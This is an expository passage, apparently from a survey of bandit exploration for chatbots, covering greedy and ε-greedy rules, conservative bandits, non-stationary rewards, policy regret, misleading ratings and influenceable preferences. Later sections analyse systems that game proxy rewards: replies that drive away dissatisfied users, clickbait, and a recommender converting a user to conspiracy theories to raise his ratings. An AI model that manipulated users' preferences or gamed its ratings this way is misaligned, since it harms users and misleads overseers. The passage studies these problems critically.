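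Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, the learner has a positive probability of using the decoy's best arm forever, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They multiply the probabilities of two independent events, that the initial trials of the other arms fit the decoy and that the average of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value. Their lower bound on the probability can be tiny because it shrinks exponentially in K/Γ², where Γ is the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between the decoy and any other function on the list. The bound is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. In the four-reply example, a single unlucky trial alone makes the greedy chatbot discard reply A in about 19% of deployments.

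If there is no decoy, greedy regret is at most logarithmic in the number of rounds. For example, if the operator knew that the best reply satisfies exactly 80% of users, but not which reply it is, measuring B at 70% would be enough to rule it out, even with no further data on A. The greedy rule works in such a problem because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm also succeeds there if it stops using an arm once it has confidently identified the arm as inferior and measured its reward.

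With contexts, the same argument applies to policies, which assign a reply to each type of user. A decoy is an inferior policy that would be optimal under some false reward function, where that function still correctly predicts the reward of every reply the policy serves. Whether such a function exists depends on the users and the model. The greedy rule succeeds if rewards are linear in the user's features and the users are diverse enough, but it may fail if the contexts vary in too few dimensions. If the operator assumes only that similar users react similarly (a Lipschitz condition), the greedy rule fails on almost all problems.

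Slivkins and colleagues conclude informally that the greedy algorithm seems to need both diverse contexts and a parametric reward model to succeed. In a parametric model, a fixed set of coefficients describes how rewards depend on the user. A linear model can use experienced customers' reactions to the manual to predict how new customers would react, provided the experienced customers differ enough to determine the coefficients. Under the Lipschitz condition, experienced customers' reactions provide little information about very different users, so if new customers never get the manual, a false belief that it would fail them can persist indefinitely. The linear model's prediction for new customers is only as good as the model, however, and Slivkins and colleagues assume throughout that the true reward function is on the learner's list.

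### A short horizon makes mistakes cheaper

The risk of getting stuck matters less if the service will run only for a short time. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule for rewards of 0 or 1 that always picks the arm with the highest score

(S + α)/(N + β),

where N is the number of times the learner has used the arm and S is the number of successes. The constants act like α invented successes in β invented trials. Zhou and colleagues require α to be at least β times the best arm's success rate, so every arm starts with a generous score and needs more bad results before the learner abandons it. Setting both constants to zero gives the ordinary greedy rule.

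They prove that the learner eventually settles on a single arm, so they split regret into two parts. The wrong-convergence part is the loss from settling on an inferior arm. It equals T times the sum, over all inferior arms, of the arm's gap times the probability of settling on it. The transient part is the loss from trying inferior arms before abandoning them, and is at most about (K − 1)(α − p₁β), where p₁ is the best arm's success rate. Larger constants raise the transient part roughly in proportion but exponentially reduce the probability of settling on an inferior arm.

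With α = 10 and β = 0, the four-reply chatbot uses each of B, C and D about 100 times before that reply's score falls to reply A's level, since 0.7 + 10/100 = 0.8. Those 300 conversations leave about 30 fewer users satisfied than if the chatbot had used A. The chatbot can settle on the wrong reply only if A's score falls to 0.7, and the probability of that is at most about 1 in 33,000 by Zhou and colleagues' bound. Over a million conversations, this risk adds at most about 3 users to the expected loss.

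With α = 3, the transient loss is only about 9 users, but the probability of settling on the wrong reply can be as high as 4.4%. Over a million conversations, that risk could mean up to 4,400 fewer satisfied users. Over 1,000 conversations, it means at most about 4 fewer, for a total loss of about 13, compared with about 26 for α = 10. The shorter the horizon, the less protection against a wrong choice is worthwhile, and for a short enough horizon, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives α = 0.

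The 33 lost users per million are far below the 147 that follow from Lai and Robbins's limit. This does not contradict the limit, which applies to learners that do well whatever the success rates, whereas α = 10 suits a gap of ten percentage points. If reply A satisfied only 72% of users, Zhou and colleagues' approximation gives about a 10% chance of settling on another reply, with an expected loss of about 2,000 satisfied users per million conversations.

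Nobody knows the success rates in advance. The Horizon-Aware version of the rule takes T as given, estimates the rates as it runs, and resets α and β each time the count for the most-used arm doubles. Zhou and colleagues simulated it with two or five arms and 600 to 1,600 rounds per arm. In all 24 settings, it had lower regret than any of thirteen standard algorithms, and its regret was on average 13.5% lower than that of the best of them.

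The ordinary greedy rule did much worse. In one two-arm setting with 1,200 rounds, its regret was 43.1, compared with 15.2 for ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 and 7.2 for Horizon-Aware. With 3,200 rounds, the figures were 114, 29.2 and 10.0. The greedy advantage therefore depends on giving every arm a generous early trial. Such a rule still serves worse replies to some users, but far fewer than random draws would over a long run.

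### A floor under total reward

An operator with a working product may care less about the best possible reply than about not falling far below the current one. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, mention dialogue systems as a case where designers may fear that testing inferior strategies does more harm than good. They require that, after every round t,

μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

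where μ(s) is the average reward of the arm used in round s and μ₀ is that of the existing policy. Here α is the fraction of reward that the operator is willing to lose, and has nothing to do with the invented successes above.

Suppose the chatbot currently uses reply B, which satisfies 70% of users, and the operator sets α to 0.1. The expected number of satisfied users must then always be at least 63% of the conversations so far. The amount above this floor is a budget. Each use of B adds 0.07 to the budget, and each use of a reply with a success rate below 63% reduces it.

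In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works out which arm an upper-confidence-bound rule like UCB1 would choose. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget that choice would leave. If the estimate is negative, it uses the existing reply instead. With high probability, the constraint holds at all times, and the extra regret is at most of order K log T/(αμ₀). Halving the permitted loss roughly doubles this extra regret. A worst-case lower bound shows that extra regret proportional to K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable. The simpler approach is to use the existing reply until the budget can cover any likely loss, but this multiplies the whole regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀).

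Over a million conversations, the guarantee means that exploration can leave at most 70,000 fewer users satisfied than reply B would have. It protects individual users much less. Suppose the operator adds the fifth reply, which satisfies only 10% of users and takes 0.53 from the budget with each use. After 100,000 conversations with B, the budget is 7,000, enough to serve the fifth reply to 13,200 users in a row without breaking the constraint. Each of them would have a 10% chance of a satisfactory reply instead of 70%. Conservative UCB would abandon this reply long before then to reduce regret, although the constraint doesn't require it to.

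ε-greedy with ε at 0.1 would meet the same floor in expectation even if every random reply failed, provided its greedy choices did at least as well as B. Only the early greedy choices, based on little data, could break it. A 10% tolerance therefore places little restriction on a fixed 10% exploration rate once the estimates are good.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the floor to learners that see information about the user before choosing. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives, which rules out bad runs that would meet the floor only in expectation. Both versions still constrain a running total, so good results for earlier users can offset a bad reply to the next one.

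*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times that of the existing policy. This would rule out the fifth reply for everyone. But the chatbot would have to rule it out before trying it, which is possible only if a model can predict the reply's success from other replies. The limit also still applies to an average, so a reply that satisfies 63% of users passes however badly the other 37% react.

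### Who bears the cost

Two ways of exploring can have the same regret but affect different users. With ε at 0.1 and reply A in the lead, random replies leave 7,500 fewer users satisfied per million, and every user runs the same risk. If the operator instead gives random replies to all 100,000 users in one region and reply A to everyone else, the regret is again 7,500, but the whole loss falls on that region. Under ε-greedy, its users would have borne only 750 of that loss. The other 900,000 users lose nothing, yet they also benefit from any improvement the test produces.

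A decaying schedule gives worse replies to early users more often than to later ones. Under Auer and colleagues' schedule with c = 6 and d = 0.1, each of the first 2,400 users has a 75% chance of getting a reply worse than A. For the millionth user, the chance is about 0.18%.

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat exploration as an externality, a side effect that some people's presence has on others. The current user would prefer the reply that looks best, but when the system explores, it withholds that reply solely to benefit future users. The paper defines minority regret as the part of total regret that falls on a minority, and examines whether a majority's presence can increase it.

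In the paper's example, a navigation service learns which of two bridges is faster. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty can use either. The service uses LinUCB, a contextual relative of UCB1 that favours options with little data. The majority quickly provides plenty of data on the top bridge, so the service tends to send users who have a choice over the bottom one. If the top bridge is faster, these users lose time because of the majority's data. Minority regret then grows like √T, whereas it would stay below a constant if the service had only minority users. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's data reduce minority regret by an amount of the same order.

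The service can't easily tell which case it is in, because the gap between the bridges is only 1/√T. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results. The same route is best for everyone who can take it, so exploration causes the harm rather than a conflict between the groups' needs.

The example proves that such harm is possible, but the losses in it are small. With a million users, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge and the gap is 0.001, so the minority can lose at most about 2.5 units of reward in total. The regional test shows more directly how large an unequal burden can be.

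Under the noisy-feature assumption, the greedy rule almost removes the problem. Raghavan and colleagues prove that its Bayesian regret for the minority is nearly as low as any algorithm can achieve, whether that algorithm learns from everyone or from the minority alone. Without enough variety in the features, a greedy rule can also fail a minority by never learning what that group needs.

Bastani and colleagues found a case of this in patient data on warfarin, a blood thinner, where the learner chose among three dose levels. Only a few patients needed the high dose, and the greedy rule never gave it. Yet the greedy rule had the lowest regret of the algorithms they tested, because within the limited dataset, the mistakes made on other patients while learning who needed the high dose outnumbered the correct doses gained. They note that the greedy rule would do poorly if mistakes on high-dose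 patients counted for more than other mistakes.

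## When users change, react and talk over many turns

The regret bounds for ε-greedy assume that each reply's average reward stays constant, that earlier choices don't affect later rewards, that the list of replies is short, and that every choice soon brings a reward that reflects how well the reply served the user. A chatbot that greets strangers with one of four openings comes close to meeting these assumptions, but one that holds open-ended conversations with returning customers breaks all of them.

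Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for help with a faulty printer. In March, a link to the manual solves the problem. In June, the manufacturer changes the software and the link no longer helps, so the reply's average reward has changed. After two useless links, the customer starts every conversation by demanding a human, and an opening that would have worked in March now fails because of what the chatbot did earlier. The chatbot also has far more than four options, since it can write any message at any turn, and fixing the printer may require the right question, test and instruction in that order. The customer finds out whether the repair has held only the next day, after the conversation has ended, so the only recorded reward is a thumbs-up for a friendly tone.

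### One change can defeat any fixed ε

A single change in the average rewards, called a breakpoint, can undo the guarantees even if users never react to the chatbot. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (posted in November 2025 and since revised), Mendelson and Tadmor derive a regret bound of T/8 for every fixed ε from a problem with no randomness in the rewards. Arm 1 always gives a reward of ½, and the other arms give 0 until arm 2 switches to 1 about halfway through the run.

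1. Before the change, arm 1 leads, so ε-greedy tries arm 2 only when it explores (and once at the start). Every trial pays 0. Call the number of these zeros B.
2. After the change, every trial of arm 2 pays 1. After y new trials its average is y/(B + y), which stays below ½ until y reaches B. The B old zeros therefore need B new successes to balance them.
3. Exploration is equally frequent in both halves of the run. By symmetry, the chance is at least 50% that the second half brings no more random trials of arm 2 than the first half did. In that case arm 2 never takes the lead.
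4. While arm 1 leads, each greedy choice loses ½. Half the rounds, times a loss of ½, times a probability of ½, comes to T/8. The greedy choices make up only a share 1 − ε of the rounds, but the losses from exploration more than cover the difference.

A larger ε doesn't help, because it adds old zeros as fast as new successes. With four arms, a million rounds and ε at 0.1, the exact form of the bound gives a regret of at least 162,500.

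UCB1 has the same weakness. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, every arm gives a reward of 0 until UCB1 has tried all of them equally often and their uncertainty bonuses are small. Arm 1 then starts to give a reward of 1, and the others a small reward. If UCB1 tries one of the others first, the small reward makes that arm's score the highest, and UCB1 keeps choosing it for the rest of the run. For four arms and a million rounds, the expected regret is at least 67% of the number of rounds.

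Both problems are worst cases, but an ordinary product update can have a similar effect. Suppose that at conversation 500,000 an update makes reply B satisfy 90% of users instead of 70%, while A stays at 80%. Under the decaying schedule with c = 6 and d = 0.1, the chatbot has by then tried B at random about 3,800 times. It collects only about 420 more random trials by the millionth conversation, which raise B's average from 70% to 72%. Raising that average to 80% would take 3,800 new trials, and exploration is now so rare that this would happen around conversation 283 million. In the second half of the million conversations, the chatbot leaves about 50,000 users unsatisfied whom reply B would have satisfied, compared with only 1,270 lost to exploration over the whole run.

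Keeping ε at 0.1 hardly changes this result. B then has 12,500 old trials and gets another 12,500 by the end of the million conversations, so its average equals A's only at that point.

The same inertia keeps a leader in front after it gets worse. If A drops from 80% to 60% at conversation 500,000, the almost half a million conversations it has already had keep its average above its rivals' 70% until close to the end of the run.

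### Forgetting old rewards

The usual remedy is to give recent rewards more weight. After each trial, the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new reward:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

The fraction, here 0.1, is the step size. In Mendelson and Tadmor's problem, arm 2's estimate now passes ½ after seven successes, regardless of how many zeros came before, because 1 − 0.9⁷ is 0.52. In the chatbot, seven new trials move B's estimate, on average, from 70% to just above 80%. With ε fixed at 0.1, the chatbot tries B at random once in 40 conversations, so seven trials take about 280 conversations.

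A plain average becomes more precise with every trial, but an estimate with a step size of 0.1 never becomes more precise than a plain average over 19 users. The estimates for replies A and B are typically off by nine or ten percentage points, about the size of the true gap between the replies, so the chatbot would often choose the worse reply. A step size of 0.01 reduces the typical error to about three points, but the estimate for B then needs 69 new trials, or about 2,800 conversations, to pass A's.

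Recency weighting also gives a reason to keep ε fixed. Discounting old data helps only if new data arrive, and the chatbot gets data on replies it isn't using only through random draws. Under the decaying schedule, B comes up at random once in 833 conversations around conversation 500,000, so seven trials take nearly 6,000 conversations. Around conversation 100 million, seven trials take more than a million. The time needed to notice a change therefore grows in proportion to the age of the service, whereas under a fixed ε it stays the same.

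A fixed ε of 0.1 leaves 7,500 fewer users satisfied per million conversations. Missing a ten-point improvement for 75,000 conversations would have the same effect. Constant exploration isn't worthwhile if nothing changes for years, but it is if improvements of this size occur every few hundred thousand conversations and would otherwise go unnoticed, provided the learner also forgets old data.

A learner should forget old data faster when rewards drift faster. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) derives the best rate for rewards that follow a model with a fixed number of coefficients. If Γ is the total drift over T rounds, the learner should discount its past data in each round by a fraction proportional to (Γ/T)^(2/3). Its regret is then of order Γ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms. With eight times as much drift, the learner should forget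 four times as fast and can expect twice the regret. An operator needs an estimate of Γ to use this rule, and is no more likely to have one than to know the gap that Auer and colleagues' schedule requires.

A sliding window is a cruder way to forget, in which the learner uses only the last τ rounds and ignores everything older. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no choice of τ makes this work well for the UCB algorithm. A short window keeps discarding the evidence that separates two similar arms, which can cost about T × √(K ln τ/τ) even if nothing ever changes. A long window can keep the learner on the wrong arm after a breakpoint for a time proportional to τ. Whatever the window, one of these problems causes a regret of at least

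(1/20) × (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

or T/20 if that is smaller. For four arms and a million rounds this is about 1,900. The proof doesn't cover ε-greedy with a window. Nor does the limit apply to every algorithm, since EXP3.S, a randomized method for rewards that may change arbitrarily, has a regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on all problems with at most one breakpoint.

Change is easier to handle when rewards can only fall, the case studied in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026). A "restless" arm gets worse with time, like a link to an ageing manual. A "rested" arm gets worse with use, like a joke that users have heard before. In both cases, a reply can't improve after the learner abandons it, so the learner only has to track the replies it is using. Constant exploration matters most when unused replies can improve.

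### When earlier replies change later reactions

The customer who demands a human after two useless links is reacting to the chatbot's past choices. Ordinary regret handles this badly because, for each conversation, it compares the chatbot's reply with another reply given the same history. The other reply is therefore judged on a customer already annoyed by the useless links, even if using it from the start would have avoided the annoyance.

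Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different comparison. If u_t is the reward in round t, which may depend on every choice so far, then in terms of rewards

Policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)].

The first sum is what the learner would have earned if it had chosen a from the start and everyone had reacted to that history instead. In ordinary regret, the first sum contains u_t(a₁, …, a_(t−1), a), which changes only the current choice. The two kinds of regret are equal when nobody reacts. When people react, a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by making the alternatives perform badly. If some reply annoys users so much that they reject whatever comes next, a chatbot that always uses it has almost no ordinary regret, because once users are annoyed, no other reply would have done better.

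A reply can look better over time because it drives users away. Suppose reply C satisfies half of all customers every time and the other half only 40% of the time, for an average of 70%, and any customer it disappoints never returns. In the second round of conversations, C satisfies 83% of the remaining customers, so it looks better than reply A, which satisfies 80% and loses nobody. The averages leave out the departed customers because they produce no more records. Policy regret would count them if the operator gives a reward of 0 to each conversation they would have had.

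No bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible reaction. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that sets all later rewards according to the learner's first choice. Before the run, the opponent picks an arm y that the learner has some probability p of choosing first. If the learner starts with y, all later rewards are 0, whatever it chooses. Otherwise they are all 1. Always choosing any other arm would have earned full rewards, so the expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT. With four replies to choose from, at least one has a probability of 25% or more of coming first, so the expected loss over a million rounds can be 250,000. The ordinary regret is zero, because no choice after the first round affects the rewards.

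Learning becomes possible again if the opponent reacts only to the last m choices. The learner then repeats each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and treats the average reward of the batch as a single observation. Reactions to earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds of each batch. If the original algorithm has a regret of R(J) after J rounds, the batched version has a policy regret of at most

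τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T, such as EXP3, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3) and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3). Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether a better method existed. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that Dekel and co-authors settled the question in 2014 with a lower bound showing that T^(2/3) is the best possible growth rate.

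This guarantee doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot, because the memory belongs to individual users. Consecutive conversations come from different people, so a batch of 30 conversations with the same opening may reach 30 users only once each. The chatbot would have to batch each user's conversations separately. For four replies and a memory of one conversation, the leading term of Arora, Dekel and Tewari's bound falls below the trivial limit T only after about 310 conversations, far more than most customers ever have with a support service.

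Drawing once per user instead of once per conversation is more practical. Each user then has a whole history with one reply, so the average total reward per user measures what policy regret compares, as long as users don't influence one another. But a few users bear the whole loss, as in the regional test. With ε at 0.1, 7.5% of users would get a worse reply every time.

### Low regret of one kind can mean high regret of the other

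Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of ordinary regret. Suppose a user likes consistency but also enjoys an occasional surprise. If the last two replies were of the same type, another reply of that type earns ½ and a reply of a new type earns ¾. If the last two replies were of different types, the user is confused and any reply earns 0.

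The best long-run policy is to stay with one type and earn ½ per round. Each surprise adds ¼ to the reward in its own round but lowers the next round's reward by ½. In each round, though, a surprise would have earned ¼ more, so a chatbot that never changes has an ordinary regret of T/4. Any policy with low policy regret has to stay with the same type in nearly all rounds, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to T.

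Arora, Dinitz and colleagues' outline of the proof uses a reward of 1 for the surprise instead of ¾, which makes the example fail. A learner that chooses A, A, B, B and so on would receive 1 and 0 in turn, averaging ½ with no regret of either kind. Any reward between ½ and 1 for the surprise restores the conflict.

Users rarely want a chatbot to fail, so an opponent built to make it fail is a poor model of them. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also study a repeated game in which the other side pursues its own interests. If both sides use learning rules that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that the last few moves have little effect on the next choice, then both also have low policy regret. EXP3 is stable in this sense. Some users change their behaviour to influence what a recommender system will show them later, according to work by Cen and co-authors cited in *The Burden of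 Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025). Whether these users adapt in a stable way is an empirical question.

A user who leaves for good resembles the unforgiving opponent in the proof, even without malice, but takes away only their own future conversations rather than all later rewards. To do comparable damage, users would have to react together, for example after a news report about one harmful answer.

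### More replies than anyone can try

ε-greedy needs many trials of each arm, so its bounds are useful only for a short list. Suppose the operator lets the chatbot choose among a million ready-made replies. With ε at 0.1, a million conversations include about 100,000 random draws, and more than 90% of the replies never come up in any of them. Better exploration can't solve this. The general lower bound of order √(KT) is of order T when there are as many arms as rounds. If a chatbot can write any text, the number of possible replies is far greater still, and almost all of them are gibberish.

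If ε-greedy chooses only the type of reply, the list of options stays short, but regret measures only the loss compared with the best type on that list. A chatbot that chooses among four openings can have zero regret even if all four are poor, and it will never try an opening that isn't on the list.

The alternative is to assume some structure, so that trying one reply gives information about others. Arora, Dekel and Tewari cover several such cases. If a reply is a point in a continuous space, such as a setting for length and another for formality, and losses are a convex function of the settings (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), policy regret is at most of order T^(4/5) against an opponent with limited memory. If a reply is any combination of k optional elements, there are 2^k possible replies, or about a million for k = 20. Under a condition called submodularity, which restricts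 how the elements' effects can combine, policy regret is at most about (m + 1) × (12kT)^(3/4). This bound grows with the number of elements rather than the much larger number of replies. But with 20 elements and a memory of one round, it falls below T only after about 220 million rounds, which is too many for it to be useful to most services.

### Conversations with several turns

If the chatbot chooses a new reply at every turn, a good conversation may need several unusual choices in a row. Suppose it has four types of reply, each conversation lasts five turns, and ε is 0.1. At each turn, each non-greedy reply has probability ε/4, or 1 in 40. The table shows how often a particular five-turn sequence occurs, by its number of non-greedy replies.

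| Turns that differ from the greedy choice | Frequency of the sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 55 conversations |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 5 | 1 in 102 million |

ε-greedy explores the neighbourhood of its current policy. It soon finds an improvement that takes one different reply, but it could run for years without once trying a better approach that differs at every turn.

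Dann and colleagues turn this observation into a measure, the myopic exploration gap. Suppose a better policy would earn V more per conversation than the current greedy one. Let c be the largest factor by which either policy produces any combination of situation and reply more often than ε-greedy exploration does. The myopic exploration gap, α, is the largest value of V/√c over all better policies. The number of conversations in which ε-greedy still follows a poor policy is at most proportional to 1/α², apart from factors for the conversation's length and the complexity of the problem. On some problems, ε-greedy does need on the order of 1/α² conversations.

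In the worst case, with K replies and H turns, the guarantee is only that

α ≥ (ε/K)^(H/2) × V.

For the five-turn chatbot, the factor in front of V is about 1 in 10,000, and its square is the 1 in 102 million in the table. Dann and colleagues print the corresponding limit on c as (ε/K)^H, but it should be (K/ε)^H, since c can't be smaller than 1.

Worst-case regret still grows more slowly than T, but only slightly. With the best ε for a known number of conversations T, each with H turns, regret is of order T^((H+1)/(H+2)), up to logarithms, or T^(6/7) for five turns. Halving the average loss per conversation would then take 128 times as many conversations, compared with eight times as many at the contextual bandit rate of T^(2/3).

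Many real conversations are easier than this. If the chatbot's reply has no effect on what the user writes next, each turn is a separate contextual bandit, and c is at most K/ε, or 40, however long the conversation lasts. A small effect raises this bound only modestly. If no reply makes any next message more than 1.2 times as likely as another reply would, c is at most 40 × 1.2⁵, or about 100. A simple question-and-answer service may come close to meeting this condition. A tutor or therapist can hardly do so, because their questions are meant to change what the other person says next.

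Frequent rewards also help. Dann and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. If the only reward is at the goal, ε-greedy must find almost the whole route by chance. With small rewards along the way, it only needs to find the next reward. For five turns with a small reward every two turns, their formulas give a 1/α² of at most 160,000, down from about 410 million. For the printer customer, such a reward might come from confirming the model number or ruling out a loose cable.

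But the rewards have to lead toward the goal. In another version of the grid, they lead to the wrong corner, and an agent that has learned to follow them needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal. A chatbot that earns a thumbs-up for each pleasant message could get stuck in the same way if fixing the printer required several tedious questions. Bonuses that cancel out over the conversation don't help either, because α depends only on each policy's total reward.

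An operator could instead treat a complete script as one arm and draw it at the start of the conversation. With four scripts and ε at 0.1, the chatbot would use each script in at least one conversation in 40 on average, even if that script differed from the current best one at every turn. This works as long as each script starts afresh in every conversation. *Chasing Ghosts* (Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz, 2014) considers policies that carry an internal state from round to round, as a tutoring plan might over a school year. Once the learning algorithm stops following such a plan, it no longer sees the rewards that would have determined the plan's next step, so it can't work out where to resume.

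Even if users don't react and there are only three policies, three states and three actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than T/(log T)^(3/2). At that rate, going from a million rounds to a trillion reduces the average loss per round by a factor of only 2.8. Feige and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows slightly more slowly than T, so learning remains possible in principle. If the learner could see the reward of every action, it could work out each policy's current state, and regret of order √T would be possible.

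### Late, missing and misleading rewards

When rewards arrive late, the chatbot acts on old information. Suppose it holds 10,000 conversations a week, and customers report a week later whether their printer still works. This delay matters mainly at the start if average rewards are constant, but if they change, the chatbot can't begin to respond until a week after each change. With a ten-point gap in satisfaction rates, each of those weeks leaves 1,000 more users unsatisfied, no matter how large ε is.

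Many users never give any feedback. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) derives a regret bound for a learner that can observe only B rewards in T rounds while the averages drift by a total of V. It is of order

T × (K log K)^(1/3) × (V/B)^(1/3).

If only 1% of conversations produce a rating, the bound is 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as large as with complete feedback, which is a moderate increase given that 99% of the data is missing. But this model assumes that the learner chooses which rewards to observe, whereas a chatbot's users decide whether to rate it.

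This difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 1% of satisfied users rate either reply positively. Reply A's failures are obvious, so 3% of its dissatisfied users rate it negatively. Reply C's wrong answers sound plausible, so only 0.5% of its dissatisfied users do. A satisfies 80% of its users and C only 70%, but 57% of A's ratings are positive, compared with 82% of C's. More exploration would only add to the misleading evidence that C is better.

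Ratings are a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the user's actual benefit. Neither ordinary regret nor policy regret can show that the proxy is wrong, since both are calculated from the recorded ratings. An operator could check the ratings against another measure of benefit for a random sample of conversations, for example by calling customers a month later.

### When the chatbot changes what users want

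If replies change what users want, even an honest and complete rating may not settle which reply is best. Suppose reply A teaches customers to repair their printers and reply B repairs the printers remotely. At first, A satisfies 80% of customers and B 70%, because most would like to learn. After ten repairs by B, customers have lost interest in learning, and from then on B satisfies 90% of them and A only 50%.

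Over 100 conversations, a customer who always gets A has 80 satisfactory ones, and a customer who always gets B has 88, so B has lower policy regret. But customers originally preferred A, and by their original standards, 100 conversations with B would have included 70 satisfactory ones. Policy regret correctly accounts for how customers react to the replies, but it gives their later ratings the same weight as their earlier ones.

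ε-greedy would settle on whichever reply took the lead early. While A leads, hardly any customer gets B often enough to change, so A keeps its 80% and B its 70%. If B leads because of a lucky start, most customers have changed after about eleven conversations, and B's results look excellent. In both cases the random trials confirm the leader, because they measure the preferences that the leading reply has preserved or created.

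In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize such problems. They give each state of mind θ, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal according to every R_θ that the person might come to have.

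In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob would rate them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories gives a higher total within three steps than withholding them. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, even though he would later want to keep seeing them.

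Carroll and colleagues argue that the original Bob isn't obviously right, because the same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome. For example, someone might at first dislike a course of therapy and later be glad of it. The reward functions alone don't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to judge which change is legitimate.

They compare eight possible definitions of the best policy and find a weakness in each.

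| What the system maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's rating at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person's final view of everything that happened | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| Ratings by the person's initial preferences | Early views become fixed, or the person ends up in a life they now dislike |
| Ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and may still have reason to influence them |
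| Ratings at each moment, with preferences required to develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The next rating only | Influence that works immediately still pays |
| Ratings by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

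ε-greedy with one reward per conversation is closest to maximizing the next rating. A short horizon prevents it from planning to change Bob over several steps, but it doesn't remove all reasons for influence. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which earns a higher rating now and makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it. A longer horizon would reveal the damage, and they note that this was one reason why YouTube explored longer horizons. But it would also make Bob's conversion worthwhile, so no choice of horizon is safe in every case.

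The paper's deliberately simple examples prove that each definition can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people or whether trained systems would find such strategies. Later work tests the second question on simulated users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, which strengthens their conclusion because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information. Their assumption that doing nothing is a well-defined alternative is more questionable, since a support chatbot that gives no answer also affects its customers.

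Some evidence suggests that short conversations can change people's values. In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated the immorality of behaviour in short stories three times. Some of the chatbot conversations were meant to make these judgements stricter, some were meant to make them more lenient, and others served as a control. The changes lasted, and participants may not have been aware of the influence. However, the persuading chatbot was given the task of changing minds, so the experiment doesn't show that a system trained on ratings would change people's values.

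A user's values can change during a conversation without being distorted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, tells its raters not to count a user as distorted for giving up a view because the model corrected a factual error, or for putting into words a value they already held. Raters have to read the conversation to apply these rules. An ε-greedy chatbot's log may not show the difference, because it can record a 1 both for a customer the chatbot persuaded and for one it helped.

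One proposed solution is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this works when only their beliefs change, but doesn't settle what to do when a fully informed person's values change, or when someone has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. In the printer example, customers who have lost interest in repairs may know how to learn them and still not want to.

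In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond to Carroll and colleagues that following the last definition in the table would often mean doing nothing, a weakness Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Since any system that people use will influence them, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The system would maximize its estimate of the user's well-being, but only with policies that keep certain quantities below set limits. One is the conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another is how much the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened.

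The second limit doesn't help Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he approves of his conversion. Protecting him would require a separate limit on how far the system may shift someone's preferences, which Kanwal and Tran also want. Such a limit treats welcome and unwelcome changes of the same size alike, so a strict one would also stop a tutor from awakening an interest in mathematics. The printer company would have to decide how far it is willing to reduce customers' interest in repairs. It would also have to ask customers about that interest separately, since B's high ratings result from the change the company would be trying to limit.

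## Tests on logged data and simulated users

Researchers can use simulations, old logs and simulated users to compare exploration rules without giving anyone a worse reply. These tests are less realistic than live ones because none includes a real person who can react to something new.

### Simulated slot machines

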